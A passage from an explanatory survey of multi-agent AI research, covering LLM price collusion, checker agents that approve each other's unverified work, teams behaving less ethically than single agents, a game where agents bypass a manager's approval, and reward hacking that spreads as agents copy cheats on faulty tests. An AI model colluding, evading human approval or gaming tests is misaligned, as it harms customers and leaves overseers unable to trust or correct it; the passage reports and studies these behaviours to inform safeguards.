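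Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price too, and after a short price war both gradually returned to their old prices. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers lowered the weight on future profits to 0.35, $\Delta$ fell to 16%, close to the 12% that could arise just from having so few prices to choose from. The programs therefore priced more or less competitively when the threat of punishment was too weak to matter.

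The 4/7 calculation assumes that cheating is punished permanently, but the programs never learned to do this. A program that keeps experimenting would eventually trigger such a punishment by accident. So 4/7 is a benchmark for one simple strategy, and real agents may use milder ones.

### Evidence from petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce, partly because firms rarely disclose details of their pricing software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

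Weaker competition explains that pattern better than more accurate demand predictions do, because those predictions should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they priced, and they couldn't observe how the programs worked. The study also provides no direct evidence about language models, which these stations weren't using.

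### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents built on GPT-4 into the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both agents' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents could not communicate, and their prompts didn't mention collusion or that the rival was a program.

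Both versions of the prompt included an instruction to seek the highest long-run profit. One reinforced this with an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Over 21 runs with each prompt, the agents charged more than the competitive price of 1.47. They averaged 1.69 with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. With the prompt that emphasized profit, they charged substantially more, sometimes exceeding the cartel price of 1.92, and earned close to the highest possible joint profit.

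The agents often warned against price wars in their notes. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore had some effect on the agents' pricing, but they explain only a small part of the high prices.

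The agents' actual retaliation was mild. Even with the prompt that stressed profit, a price cut of 10 cents by one agent was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round, whereas the Q-learning programs had responded with a price war. Economists often reserve the word collusion for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments, and the evidence that these agents colluded is weaker by that standard. They may have kept prices high largely out of caution, though customers would pay the same either way.

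Fish and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. Given the prompt that stressed profit, the newer agents still overcharged, with an average price of 1.79. Their profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, well below the 70–90% that the Q-learning programs achieved.

### What changes when sellers can talk?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game in which three to eight AI sellers had the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche.

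Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, in this case close to 10. To distinguish collusion from competition, we would need to know how far above 10 the prices were, which Anthropic doesn't report. The price floors are better evidence, though an agreement on a floor doesn't prove that the sellers kept to it. In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, agents often agreed on prices and then undercut each other.

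*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment, an auction in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. The agents could message each other, but their prompts didn't suggest coordinating. Agents built on each of the 13 models tested tried to fix prices in some games. Another language model, o3, rated the evidence of illegal conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. When sellers couldn't message each other, some arranged prices with a buyer instead.

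These ratings show how readily agents propose a cartel, but not how much more the buyers paid. They also depend on the judgement of o3, which was one of the models tested. Even so, the wide range between models suggests that a profit goal and a chat channel don't by themselves determine how readily agents try to collude.

### Are these markets too artificial?

Slow learning used to be a strong reason to doubt that pricing programs would collude in practice. In a typical version of the Q-learning experiment, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, although their prices began to rise much earlier. A rival could also exploit them while they were learning. Language models largely avoid this problem because they have already been trained on a great deal of text, including textbooks on competition, and Anthropic's agents needed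 three rounds.

A more serious objection is that most experiments use identical sellers. Keppo and colleagues tested sellers with different levels of patience, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. They prompted patient agents to maximise profits over a long period and short-sighted agents to seek immediate profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
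|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language-model agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices considerably. Model size was an exception, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. A market where firms have different software, data and goals may therefore be safer than the basic experiments imply.

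The number of sellers also mattered. Three agents took longer than two to settle on high prices but ended up charging more. Five agents never colluded, more likely because they found it too hard to settle on a common price without talking than because they were impatient. In the kettle market, the weight that sellers must give the next round for collusion to hold rises only from 0.57 with three sellers to 0.64 with five. A private channel could remove the coordination problem, which may be why Anthropic found agreements in a game with up to eight sellers.

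Real sellers may also vary less than this objection implies. Many firms could use the same few models, and Fish and colleagues point out that sellers can already share ready-made prompts for pricing. But similarity can break up a cartel. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents all chose the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores.

### How much depends on the prompt?

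The results also depend on a few words in the prompt. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent told to stress profit with one told about undercutting, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the second agent charged less and earned more than its rival. An operator that noticed this might prefer the undercutting prompt, which would push prices down somewhat, though not to the competitive level.

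Small changes to agents' instructions can also have unexpected effects. Fish and colleagues told some agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, this should make a cartel harder to sustain. The average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685, while the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Perhaps mentioning the future drew more attention to it.

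Clearer instructions steer agents more reliably. In Keppo and colleagues' study, two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. Short-sighted agents also competed in the games that Yao and colleagues studied, while agents coached to cooperate could do so. When the prompt only asked agents to maximize total profit over several rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on their random first moves.

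In one of the Cournot games, two agents formed a cartel without exchanging messages. Each began by producing the competitive quantity of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4. The other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75, the most profitable quantity for the pair. When the researchers made one agent produce 5.625, the other went back to 5, then returned to 3.75 after its partner had cut back. Both agents started to produce more again as the game neared its end, which fits the theory because punishment deters less when few rounds remain.

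A profit goal doesn't always lead to collusion, and some of the most cooperative agents had a prompt that came close to telling them how to cooperate. But the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment had no such instructions, so a shop owner who only asks for good long-run profits could end up with collusive prices without intending it. Asking the model beforehand whether it would collude may not help, because ChatGPT told the researchers that it wouldn't help them do so.

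### When a checker approves everything

Agents can also collude inside one organisation, at its expense. Suppose the shop has a checker that must approve each new fee the profit agent proposes. The shop scores the profit agent on the fees that go ahead, and the checker on how many reviews it finishes without a dispute. Both scores rise if the checker approves everything. This arrangement is more stable than the kettle cartel because neither agent can gain by breaking it.

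*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a game from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) and uses it for a further experiment. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs and then decide whether to accept the other's work. A rule allows them to accept only after reading the other agent's complete log, which runs from 2,000 to 24,000 characters. But in Cahyono's version they can exchange only two rounds of messages of 200 characters each, so the log never fits, and the agents can follow the rule only by rejecting the work.

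The reward encourages agents to accept each other's work. An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether the work was done properly, and accepting usually earns the points. Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's summaries, while in others one agent privately decided to relax the rule.

This is a mild form of collusion. Each agent can earn its reward by accepting summaries, whatever the other does, and the agents could not follow the rule while doing useful work. Cahyono considers their initial decision to accept summaries a reasonable adaptation. The greater worry is that agents may not return to the rule once the reward is gone.

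### Collusion that outlasts its reward

To test this, Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted each other's work twice, then saved their histories. Each pair continued from its saved history under different conditions. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models, and the table shows how often both agents accepted in the later rounds.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
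|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. Once started, collusion could continue without it. One Gemini agent wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn" but still accepted. Even the fall to 56% for GPT-6-Luna wasn't consistent enough across histories to rule out chance.

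The agents' memories seem to have sustained the behaviour, since deleting them entirely always ended it. Deleting one part often didn't, and the part that mattered differed between models. In another test, agents whose history was mostly rejections began accepting almost immediately when a new rule allowed them to rely on summaries, so they weren't simply repeating their past behaviour.

Replacing one agent in a colluding pair reliably ended the collusion only when the reward also stopped. In that case, the new agent never accepted unverified work, though the remaining agent still did in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. Among pairs running Gemini, it formed again within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which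 the new agent ran a different model. Q-learning pricing programs, by contrast, tend to stop colluding when they meet an unfamiliar rival, because each has learned to respond to one particular partner.

The colluding agents could still check work. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through and planted faulty work, the agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. But Cahyono planted faults only after the logs could be sent, so the results don't show how much faulty work the agents would have accepted based on a summary alone, which limits what we can conclude about harm.

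The exact rates may not apply to other checkers. Cahyono selected pairs that had started to collude within ten rounds, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. The agents also kept a full transcript of their past, which many working systems would shorten or summarise.

### Where does the law draw the line?

Competition law mainly concerns dealings between separate firms, so it does little to help a firm whose own agents approve each other's work. For rival sellers, much depends on whether they have an agreement. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the relevant part of the Sherman Act doesn't require sellers to compete but "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete" (quoted in a talk by Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski, 2025).

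Messages like those in Anthropic's private channel would be strong evidence of an agreement if people had written them. It is less clear what they prove when agents wrote them and each firm had asked only for profit. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, argues that autonomous agents are hard to handle under laws that rely on human intent and agreement. But a firm can't count on this as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 warning from Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

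Parallel pricing, where sellers follow each other's prices without agreeing to, is usually legal. Agents like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment could therefore raise prices without their operators clearly breaking the law, even if customers paid as much as they would to a cartel. Banning parallel pricing would be difficult because a shop can't compete sensibly without looking at its rivals' prices, and competition itself often pushes those prices together.

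Shared pricing software falls between these cases, because rivals can coordinate through a supplier without contacting each other. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords to help them align their rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, but could still train its models on such data once it was at least 12 months old.

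Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for the theory behind the case, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less data. But the comparison is loose, because their experiment limited one seller's access to its rival's past prices, while the settlement would restrict private data for every landlord using the software. Limiting every seller's information might have a very different effect from limiting one seller's.

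California's broader law, AB 325, passed in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers pricing methods that use competitors' data and are shared by two or more firms. Firms may not use such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another firm into adopting the prices the method recommends. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

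Neither restrictions on private data nor California's law clearly covers rivals that separately choose the same language model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how relying on one pre-trained model could lead two sellers to collude. If each seller chose the model independently and gave it only public prices, there would be no private data to restrict, and a court might not find the agreement or coercion that California's law requires.

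## Do better-behaved individual agents solve the problem?

Where the law leaves gaps, much depends on how agents behave. One view is that developers can solve most of the problem by training agents to be honest, lawful and considerate. The behavior of some recent models supports this view. Opus 5.5 rejected every chance to collude in Andon Labs' arena, and Mythos 5 ended nearly all its fights over the migrated program in a truce.

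The opposing view is that good conduct by each agent doesn't ensure good conduct by the group, so operators also have to change the incentives and rules agents work under. Anthropic concludes from its experiments that neither greater intelligence nor better individual alignment naturally produces coordination. Anderson argues that a group can lack a safety property that all its members have, or gain a dangerous capability that none of them has.

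The message model partly supports each view. Honesty and respect for the law wouldn't help the three agents, since sending a third message is neither a lie nor a crime, but consideration for the other agents would. If each agent adds a fraction $w$ of the other two agents' scores to its own, each sends $12/(4+2w)$ messages.

| Weight on each other agent's score | Messages each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
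| 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 36 |

Agents that care half as much about each other as about themselves recover 84% of the loss, so they don't have to be fully altruistic. But a single selfish agent can exploit the others. If two agents give everyone's score full weight and the third counts only its own, the third sends 6 messages and the other two send none. The total score is still 36, but the selfish agent gets all of it.

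It also matters whose interests the agents consider. In the kettle market, sellers that give full weight to each other's profits form a cartel. If they also gave equal weight to customers' surplus, they would sell 12 kettles at a price of zero, and shops would soon stop using them.

### Fishing, sharing and breaking promises

Studies from 2024 and 2025 tested whether language models restrain themselves for the good of a group. The models and their scores are now out of date, but the reasons they succeeded or failed are still informative.

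*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit, so together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. They choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

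Most models exhausted the resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, made it last all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Poor foresight was part of the problem. When the researchers added a sentence warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, it lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues treat this as moral reasoning of the form "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many models couldn't reliably calculate, and having that number may have helped as much as the moral reasoning.

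Either way, this supports the view that better-behaved agents would get better results. But a single selfish agent could disrupt their cooperation. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the resource lasted in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and the total catch fell by almost half.

More reasoning didn't reliably produce more cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with SanctSim, a game for seven agents. Agents chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other and a group without such sanctions. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in its group's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. If all seven agents were in the same group, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only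 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and usually chose the group without sanctions. Sanctions that agents can opt out of may therefore fail to reach the agents that most need them. But the paper's title overstates the case against reasoning. Another model, o3-mini, contributed more as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, although the last figure comes from a single run.

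*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, which, unlike the previous two games, made selfishness explicitly wrong. The profitable choice might mean breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. All nine models cooperated more when the story gave them a moral reason to, but the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In a neutral version of the same games, those two models cooperated 0% and 32.8% of the time.

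The better-behaved agents also earned less. On a scale from the worst available payoff (0%) to the best (100%), GPT-4o-mini's payoff fell from 68% to 24%. In rounds where falling below a payoff threshold could eliminate it, it stayed above the threshold 52% of the time, down from 86%. If operators keep whichever agents earn most, they will tend to replace the well-behaved ones, and better training doesn't remove that incentive.

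### Teams that act less ethically than one agent

Agents that behave well individually can also behave badly as a team, even when none of them gains at another's expense. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a single agent with teams of agents that ran the same model and shared a goal. In ten of the 12 tasks, they had to write a consulting proposal for a scenario based on conduct that an American regulator had penalised. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, they had to build a news recommender, using data in which false stories drew more views, and a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

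With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also rated the single agents' work higher, at 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' work.

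Dividing the work among agents seems to have weakened their sense of responsibility. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without objecting. When an agent did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

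Every agent had the same goal and gained nothing extra by ignoring a colleague, so rival incentives don't explain these failures. The failures are closer to bad teamwork habits, which better training might correct. To test this, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
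|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap on the first two tasks. It also removed most of the teams' business advantage there, so the teams may have been effective partly because they were willing to propose harmful things. On the news task, teams and single agents improved equally, so the gap didn't change. Teams running GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both in teams and alone. Operators therefore can't infer a team's conduct from tests of one agent, but they shouldn't assume the team will be worse either.

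Anthropic found a similar pattern when it tested group decisions. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among the agents. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running most models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, but groups running Mythos 5 did so in about 85%.

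### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An operator might hope to stop agents that behave badly. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gave a theoretical reason why an agent might allow this, which is that it knows its own estimate of what is good may be wrong. Suppose an agent thinks that an advertising campaign is equally likely to gain 4 points or lose 2. Launching it is worth 1 point on average. Asking a manager who knows the answer and would block a bad campaign is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

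*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed that this reasoning can fail with two agents. In the paper's example, each agent controls one campaign and can launch it, wait for the manager's decision or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly.

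Both agents pursue what is best for the firm, but they disagree about what that is. Each expects that, on average, its own campaign will gain 0.48 and the other agent's will lose 0.48. If one agent scraps its campaign, the other values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48, so it prefers to wait. Each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. The table shows what each expects when neither scraps its campaign, with agent 1's estimate first.

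| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects slightly more from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39), because if it waits, the manager could run only the other campaign. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). The only equilibrium is for both to bypass the manager, although each would expect more if both waited.

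The agents have no conflicting goals, but each has an incentive to act first because it distrusts the other's judgement. This result depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the best available option, waiting could never be worse than launching. The agents also choose simultaneously, cannot talk, and keep their estimates even though they know they disagree. Real agents might compare their evidence before acting.

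Agrawal and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if neither campaign affects what the other is worth. Agents that are corrigible alone are then corrigible together, just as the messaging agents stopped harming each other when they had separate customers. They call this case "knife-edge" because even a slight interaction can break it. For example, with the same uncertainty and the same manager, an agent waits as long as it expects its campaign to add no more than 0.5. If it expects 0.4, and running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it launches when the other agent does. An agent that expected 0.2 would still wait, so a small interaction changes the behaviour only of agents already close to launching without it.

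An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues has a more hopeful example, in which two countries' agents respond to a cyberattack. If both wait for human approval, they each get a payoff of 6, and if both act without it, they each get 3. Both outcomes are equilibria, so agents that could reassure each other might choose to wait. None of these mathematical examples measures how often language models would bypass a manager.

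### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six main models and 20,111 agents. Vaid registered each design and prediction in advance. Every agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

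Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 44% of them (30 of 68) cheated, so the first cheats were a response to how the system judged the work.

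Other agents then copied the cheating. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. They weren't competing with their teammates, so rivalry can't explain this. They seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

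That is still a high rate, and rejecting cheats from the start didn't prevent copying either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat too. An agent whose correct code keeps failing can learn from a rejected cheat how to make the test pass.

The cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation, much as the collusion in Cahyono's experiment depended on the agents' memories. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where no submission carried a label, rising from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of those agents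 cheated when they moved to a second problem.

A warning from an honest colleague in the team's chat could help, but timing mattered. After the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

The best evidence for training better agents is that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, rather than copying the cheat, in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted one. In a similar experiment, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating from 9% to 86%. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Opus 5.5's resistance may depend on the version or the task.

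About 80% of Vaid's agents ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results show how readily cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in ordinary work. There are signs that cheating also spreads outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes false mathematical proofs spreading through a library that agents shared. Anderson describes a real security incident in which an agent justified continuing partly because its peers were doing the same. He cautions that those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat, in which case their peers' example was more an excuse than a
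motive.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Agents can fail in the same way without seeing each other's work. Copies of one model differ only in their context and tools, so they tend to make similar choices in similar situations. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

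Mistakes can do much more harm when all the agents make them at once. Suppose that in any month, each of the five agents fishing in the lake has a 10% chance of taking 20 tons instead of 10. If one agent does so, 40 tons remain and double to 80, so the group can recover by catching less. If all five do, the lake is empty. That happens in one month out of 100,000 if the agents choose independently, but in one month out of ten if they are copies that always choose alike. A test of one agent would give the same result in both cases, because each agent still overfishes 10% of the time.

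Real agents fall between these extremes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study in which three agents sorted cases by urgency. They erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A second copy of an agent may therefore catch fewer of the first copy's mistakes than an operator expects.

Anthropic's agents all cheated at once in their repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could talk to each other. The payoffs gave them an incentive to cheat, and they did so at the same time because they were copies with shared habits. In the shop's version of the game, two agents that always choose alike can only get 3 each or 2 each, so a copy that took this into account would have a reason to cooperate.

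Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run Claude. Uniformity can also help. If one copy of Opus 5.5 reports a faulty test, the others probably will too, and a developer that trains out a bad habit removes it from every copy at once.

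## Which changes restore cooperation, and what do they cost?

Training changes how agents respond to their scores. An operator can also change the scores themselves, and in the message model that is enough to recover all the lost value. Changing the scores is harder when the agents belong to different operators, because then nobody can change all of them.

### One score for everyone

Suppose the shop gives each messaging agent the total value, $N(12-N)$, as its score. Each agent now counts the harm its messages do to the others, so none gains by pushing the total above 6. But the score doesn't determine who sends those 6 messages. Each agent's best choice is whatever brings the total to 6, so the splits (2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (6, 0, 0) are all equilibria.

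Agents that haven't agreed on how to divide the messages can do worse than selfish ones. Suppose three agents start with 3 messages each and all respond at once to last week's numbers. Each sees 3 messages too many and cuts its own to zero. A week later, each sees no messages and sends 6. The customer gets 18 messages, each worth −6, for a total of −108. The agents can avoid this by revising one at a time. The first agent drops to zero, the total falls to 6, and the other two have no reason to change.

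### Charging for the harm

The shop could instead keep the individual scores and deduct 4 points per message. Each agent then scores $n_i(12-N)-4n_i$, and all three settle at 2 messages each. The deduction is 4 because, at the best total, one more message takes a point from each of the 4 messages the other agents send.

To set the charge, the shop has to know this harm, and a wrong guess can waste the whole benefit.

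| Charge per message | Messages each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 33.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 36 |
| 8 | 1 | 27 |

The right charge also depends on the setting. It would be 5.4 with ten agents. If each agent had its own customer, it would be zero, and a charge of 4 would lower the total from 108 to 96.

### Scoring each agent on the difference it makes

A difference reward gives an agent the group's result minus the result the group would have had without it:

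$$D_i = G(\text{all agents}) - G(\text{all agents except } i).$$

When the three agents send 2 messages each, the total is 36. Without one of them, the other two would send 4 messages between them, worth 8 each, for a total of 32. The agent's difference reward is therefore 4. If it doubles its messages to 4, the total falls to 32 and its reward falls to 0, whereas its individual score would rise from 12 to 16. The rule works like a charge that adjusts itself, so the shop doesn't need to know the right amount in advance. But the shop does need to know what the others would have achieved without the agent, and the agents still have to settle how many messages each one sends.

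A shared score gives agents the same incentives, but they may learn much faster from a difference reward. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested this in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* with 168 simulated agents that each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night was most valuable with 6 visitors and worth almost nothing when crowded. The best arrangement puts 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

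Agents with difference rewards found this arrangement. An agent in the crowd has no reason to switch to a good night, because a seventh visitor would slightly lower that night's value. Under a simpler rule that divides each night's value equally among its visitors, that agent would get about 0.31 for joining a good night and almost nothing for staying in the crowd. So it joins, others do the same, and every night fills up.

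| Scoring rule | Value of a typical week after 2,000 weeks |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| Shared score | 6.01 |
| Equal division of each night's value | 3.25 |

The agents with a shared score also reached the best result, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In an easier version, where only one night counted, they took five times as long. When 168 agents all affect one score, an agent can hardly tell whether its own choice helped. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that the subtraction removes some of the "noise" of the other agents' activity.

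These agents learned by trial and error, so the gap in speed may matter less for a language model that can read how its score works. The researchers also had a formula for the bar's value, so they could recalculate it without one agent's visit. Removing one agent's work from a shared codebase is much harder, because the other agents have built on it. An operator could repeat the whole job without each agent in turn, but with ten agents that would take eleven runs, including the original.

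It may take less effort to look for particular rewards that credit the wrong agent. Urgun and Gungor gave a language model measurements of which actions a reward favoured and which agent got the credit, and had it rewrite the reward. In the cooking game, agents trained on the rewritten reward scored 87.2, compared with 65.6 for the handwritten reward and 37.3 for one the same model produced without the measurements. Each reward was tested in only five training runs, so the gain over the handwritten reward could be due to chance.

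The measurements also exposed a less obvious flaw in a game where two agents had to collect each item of food together. The handwritten reward increased when an agent approached the food nearest to it, even if that took the pair further from any food they could both reach soon. With the repaired reward, the pair collected all the food in 75% of games, up from 43%. But Urgun and Gungor had to design the measurements separately for each type of task, and each search could use as much training as six full runs.

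### When the agents have to split the proceeds

A shop can give every agent the same score because a score is only a number, but money has to be divided, which brings back the incentive problem.

Suppose three agents belong to different firms, which split their joint earnings equally. An effort that costs an agent $1 adds $2 to the total, but the agent would get back only about $0.67, so it doesn't make the effort. If all three agents free-ride, as economists call it, the firms together miss a gain of $3.

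*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) showed that no other way of dividing the earnings solves the problem. As Rasmusen (1987) states the theorem, a contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can't induce them to choose the efficient level of effort.

The example shows why. The three agents earn 6 if they all work and 4 if one stops. An agent will keep working only if stopping would cut its share by at least 1. The firms see only the total, so they can't tell who stopped, and all three shares must fall by at least 1. The shares must therefore fall by at least 3 in all, but the total falls by only 2. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* gives a more general argument, in which each member must receive the full value of a little extra output, but that value can be paid out only once.

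Holmström's solution is to add an outsider who can keep some of the money. Suppose three agents each add 2 to the total by working. Each gets 2 if the total reaches 6, and the outsider keeps everything if it doesn't. An agent that stops while the other two work saves 1 but loses 2, so all three working is an equilibrium. Nobody working is also an equilibrium, because one agent can't reach the target alone. The outsider also earns 4 if exactly one agent stops, which gives it a reason to want that to happen.

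A single operator can avoid free-riding by giving every agent the group's full score. Effort that uses 1 unit's worth of tokens then brings the agent a benefit of 2. If the operator divides the score among the agents instead, they again have an incentive to free-ride.

### Learning how much to share

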